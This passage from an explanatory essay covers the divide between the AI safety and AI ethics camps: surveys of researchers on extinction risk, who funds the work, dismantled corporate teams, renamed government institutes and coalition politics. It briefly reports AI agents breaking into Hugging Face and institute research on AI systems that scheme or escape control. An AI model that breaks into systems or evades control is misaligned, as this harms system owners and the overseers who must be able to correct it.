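That rise is odd, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could ruin humanity and can't be more likely than all of them together. Chance differences between the groups may explain part of it, but the answers are probably better evidence of how uneasy AI researchers are than of how likely extinction is. That unease has been fairly stable. When all participants estimated the chance that machines better than people at every task would have an extremely bad effect in the long run, the median was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Even so, 68% in 2023 thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

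Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the framing of the questions. Worried people may also have been more willing to reply. Grace answers in *FAQ* that her team wrote to about 20,000 researchers, described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and heard from 15%. Participants who had thought little or not at all about the effects of such machines also gave a median of 5%, so activists didn't produce the result. However, this means the typical answer comes partly from people who had hardly considered the question.

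If researchers who put the danger at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as the rest, they would make up about 31% of everyone invited, rather than 47%. That is still a large minority.

Critics of AI safety can cite a survey from University College London (UCL). In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 replies from summer 2024. They asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted the 3,718 answers by hand. The table gives the four most common worries and four that matter to the dispute between the camps.

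| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

O'Donovan and colleagues present the last figure as a corrective to AI safety's focus on speculative risks. But bias, the best-known concern of AI ethics, was mentioned only slightly more often. The result also depends on how the answers are grouped. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, notes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that more people mentioned control or alignment than existential risk. Existential risk, alignment, advanced AI and human disempowerment add up to 10.4%, compared with 12.3% for bias, privacy and inequality. Both totals may be slightly too high, because one answer could be placed in up to three categories.

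The two surveys' findings are compatible. A researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about fraud, because she sees it every week. Each team also criticizes the other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues think that asking researchers for probabilities wrongly treats them as able to predict the future. Grace says UCL's response rate was 4%, while UCL reports 7.6%. Both figures are right. UCL invited 99,516 researchers, and its figure counts the 7,595 who started the survey, while Grace's counts only the 4,260 who were included in the analysis.

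Grace and colleagues also asked 1,345 of their participants how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information came top, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Ranked by extreme concern alone, biased systems that make injustice worse came sixth, and a powerful AI system that causes a catastrophe because its goals were set wrongly came seventh.

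In the same survey, 70% of participants wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016. This figure does not measure support for the catastrophe camp, because Grace and colleagues defined AI safety research broadly, as AI research aimed mainly at minimising risks rather than improving capabilities. They gave half of the participants an extra example about bias, which made no difference to the answers. The catastrophe camp worries that an advanced system might do exactly what people ask for and not what they want, and 54% thought this was at least a very important problem. But participants did not generally think it more valuable to work on this problem now than on other problems in AI.

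Many researchers have also never encountered the arguments for worrying about catastrophic risks from AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey that about a tenth of the 1,090 invited experts answered. Of those respondents, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, one of the main reasons for that concern. Respondents who knew the least about AI safety were also the least worried. This may be because the arguments persuade people who read them, or because only people who are already worried read them.

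A later study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), put both camps' concerns on one scale. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks over the next five years using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then change their ratings. Assuming that nobody takes new precautions, they rated dangerous capabilities and competition between developers as the most severe risks, both at 3.49 out of 5. Weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power and false information made up the rest of the top five. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030, and gave dangerous capabilities 21.5%.

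These figures are higher than AI Impacts' 5%, but "catastrophe" here includes much smaller harms. A million deaths would qualify, as would a $100 billion loss, which one very bad cyberattack might cause without killing anyone. Treating the two as equal values a life at $100,000, whereas US regulators typically use more than $10 million. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels on their scale may not be equivalent. The ranking of the risks is more useful than the percentages, and it doesn't favour either camp. The five risks that stayed above 10% even with sensible precautions include inequality and unemployment as well as dangerous capabilities.

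Researchers may have become more cautious since the incidents of 2026. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 35% of participants said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39% said faster progress would. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The two surveys' questions differed, so opinion may have changed less than the figures did.

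### Who pays for the research

AI safety has one very large private funder, Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2017 it gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit. In early 2025 it invited applications for about $40 million in grants for technical safety research.

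There is no comparable figure for AI ethics because its money comes in smaller amounts from many sources and is hard to identify. A foundation may record a grant for work on face recognition under civil rights, and a law professor's ordinary university salary may cover her work on algorithms. The largest recent commitment is probably Humanity AI, through which ten American foundations promised in October 2025 to give $500 million over five years. That money will also support work on education, culture and jobs, so nobody can say how much will reach researchers who study bias.

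The US National Science Foundation has backed both camps with programmes of similar size. In 2019 it joined Amazon in a programme on fairness in AI worth up to $20 million. In 2023 it announced a $20 million programme on the safety of machine-learning systems, with Open Philanthropy as a partner. Each programme took money from a donor with a stake in the subject.

Companies don't publish what they spend on either kind of work, and their promises are not a reliable guide to it. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would give a new safety team, Superalignment, a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far. Fortune reported the following year that the team never got it.

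### What happened to the teams inside companies

Ethics researchers were the first to lose their jobs. In December 2020 Gebru left Google in a dispute over "Stochastic Parrots", after managers told her to withdraw the paper or take Google employees' names off it. Google said she had resigned, but she said it had fired her. Two months later Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who had led the ethical AI team with Gebru, and accused Mitchell of moving files out of the company. Elon Musk cut Twitter's team on machine-learning ethics soon after he bought the company in 2022. Microsoft closed its ethics and society team the following spring, though it kept a separate office for responsible AI. In November 2023 Meta broke up its responsible AI team and moved most of the members to work on generative AI.

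OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after forming it, when both of the team's leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Soon afterwards, Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) said that everyone claimed to support AI safety but meant different things by it.

This history doesn't suggest that companies protected one camp at the other's expense. Both kinds of team had the job of finding reasons to delay or change a product. But the people who left had very different prospects. Leike went to Anthropic. His co-leader, Ilya Sutskever, founded Safe Superintelligence, which raised $1 billion within a few months. Gebru started DAIR with $3.7 million from foundations. Sutskever's investors wanted a superintelligence more than they wanted safety research, but more companies will compete to hire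 a safety researcher who can train advanced models than someone who audits those models for bias.

In 2026 more people publicly quit over safety. Benton left Anthropic's safety team to campaign for holding AI companies to account, and Coxon resigned in September with his warning about extinction. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Christiano then said he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) reported that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that such an event was "entirely possible if we do not act". By then, OpenAI had paused some work on its most advanced models.

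On 8 October Bengio urged staff who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies. The case for leaving is that these people give a company their skill and good reputation, and may talk themselves into believing that the work is safe. Anthropic has long defended its own existence by arguing that if somebody is going to build powerful AI anyway, it is better for developers who care about safety to be among the leaders. This argument can also serve as an answer to Bengio, but it needs some limit, because it would justify staying at almost any company that is slightly more careful than its rivals. Anthropic's critics want to know what the company would have to do for its own safety staff to leave.

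Staff who stay can sometimes use their position. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The comments published with it include ones from John Schulman, a co-author of the 2016 paper about the cleaning robot, and Laura Weidinger, who led the Google DeepMind work on sociotechnical evaluation. A government can more easily dismiss such a request when it comes from outsiders. But the signers asked for the means to slow down later, and did not promise to stop working on anything themselves.

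### How governments dropped the word "safety"

Britain and the United States announced AI Safety Institutes in November 2023, around the time of the Bletchley Park summit. Japan, Singapore, Canada and South Korea followed. In February 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It added that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

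The US body became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. He said the centre would help American companies innovate while checking that their systems were secure. Wired had reported in March that new instructions to the institute's outside partners included a request to reduce "ideological bias" and no longer mentioned "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness".

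Both camps lost a word from official use, but the ethics camp lost more of its work. The British institute has kept studying whether AI systems scheme or escape control, including in its paper on chimpanzees and its test of Claude Mythos 5. The US centre still had orders to investigate cyberattacks and biological weapons. Discrimination was never the main focus of either institute, and work on it now fell outside the British institute's stated purpose.

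Critics also accused the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs and which grew out of the Bletchley summit, of neglecting bias and fairness in its first full edition, of January 2025. That was a little harsh, because the edition had a section on bias among the malfunctions, and others on privacy and copyright. The complaint fits the February 2026 edition much better. It was limited to emerging risks at the frontier of AI's capabilities, and none of its eight sections on particular risks was devoted to bias. Its writers could defend this on the same grounds as the drafters of the EU code of practice, who left discrimination off their compulsory list. But a minister who reads only this report for an overview of AI's dangers will learn little about bias, the harm that ethics researchers have documented best.

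### More than two sides

Journalists have tried for years to improve on the division into two camps. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) distinguished people who feared far-off disasters, people who worried about today's chatbots and deepfakes, and people concerned with business and national security. NPR's guide to the factions, *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), describes a range of competing voices and ideologies. Its illustration shows Gebru, Hinton, Amodei, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, the White House's AI adviser David Sacks and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

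Those six people are hard to place on a single spectrum. Sacks and Bannon have both worked for Trump, but Bannon signed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, while Sacks opposes most AI regulation. Sacks has accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture" based on fear-mongering. Gebru makes a similar charge, but she thinks the companies are avoiding regulation, while he thinks they are inviting too much of it. Hinton and Gebru disagree about extinction, but neither trusts the companies to police themselves.

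The safety camp is also divided. In November 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* attacked Anthropic, the company that had done most to present itself as the safe choice, for racing to develop AI that builds better AI. Three years earlier Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and many of the field's best-known researchers had signed the same one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI, but it didn't say whether people who believed it should be building such systems.

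The Trump administration refuses to slow AI development. Axios quotes a Treasury official: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". American voters seem to have other priorities. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers, but slightly fewer than half said so of competing with China. Some security specialists are worried too. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, most participants expected systems close to general human ability within a few years, and a sizeable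 minority feared that people would lose control of the future.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in September that Americans wanted AI development slowed but not stopped, which falls short of the ban MIRI's leaders ask for. Polls overstate concern about extinction when they offer people a statement to agree with. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed with the wording of the extinction statement, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). But when a 2025 poll by the group Seismic had people compare their worries about AI, existential risk came last in every demographic group.

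Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues from the Seismic result that safety advocates need voters on their side. Safety researchers spent years persuading executives and officials in private, and the public hardly knew who they were. A protest against the AI race in San Francisco in March 2026 drew a couple of hundred people at most. By then Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by investors and AI executives, had reported raising more than $75 million. The article argues that safety advocates can't match that money, but that voters will join them out of concern about jobs, children, surveillance or data centres near schools. Alex McCoy, an organiser at the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that people with such concerns may well believe in the larger danger too.

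The commentator Anton Leicht fears that a movement covering every concern about AI would drop the issue of extinction as soon as it had to bargain. Causes that draw large protests, such as a halt to data centres, don't always make good policy. He thinks safety advocates' best assets are their credibility as experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and they could lose both by campaigning clumsily.

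Leicht's fear has some basis, since present harms have victims who vote, but the one large test so far went against it. Bernie Sanders, whose politics centre on billionaires and workers, visited Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI's offices in February 2026. By September he was preparing a bill to ban superintelligence, so the alliance with a populist put MIRI's main demand before Congress. The alliance also tied that demand to one of the most left-wing members of the Senate, at a time when few Americans thought either party had an advantage on AI (Ortutay and Sanders).

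The broader coalition may gain ground over time in any case. Transformer was writing in the spring, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and before Coxon resigned. Even so, Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, expects competition between the companies to make a slowdown unlikely, whatever their leaders now say they want. If he is right, safety advocates will need people who can put pressure on politicians to act, and truck drivers worried about their jobs outnumber researchers worried about human survival.
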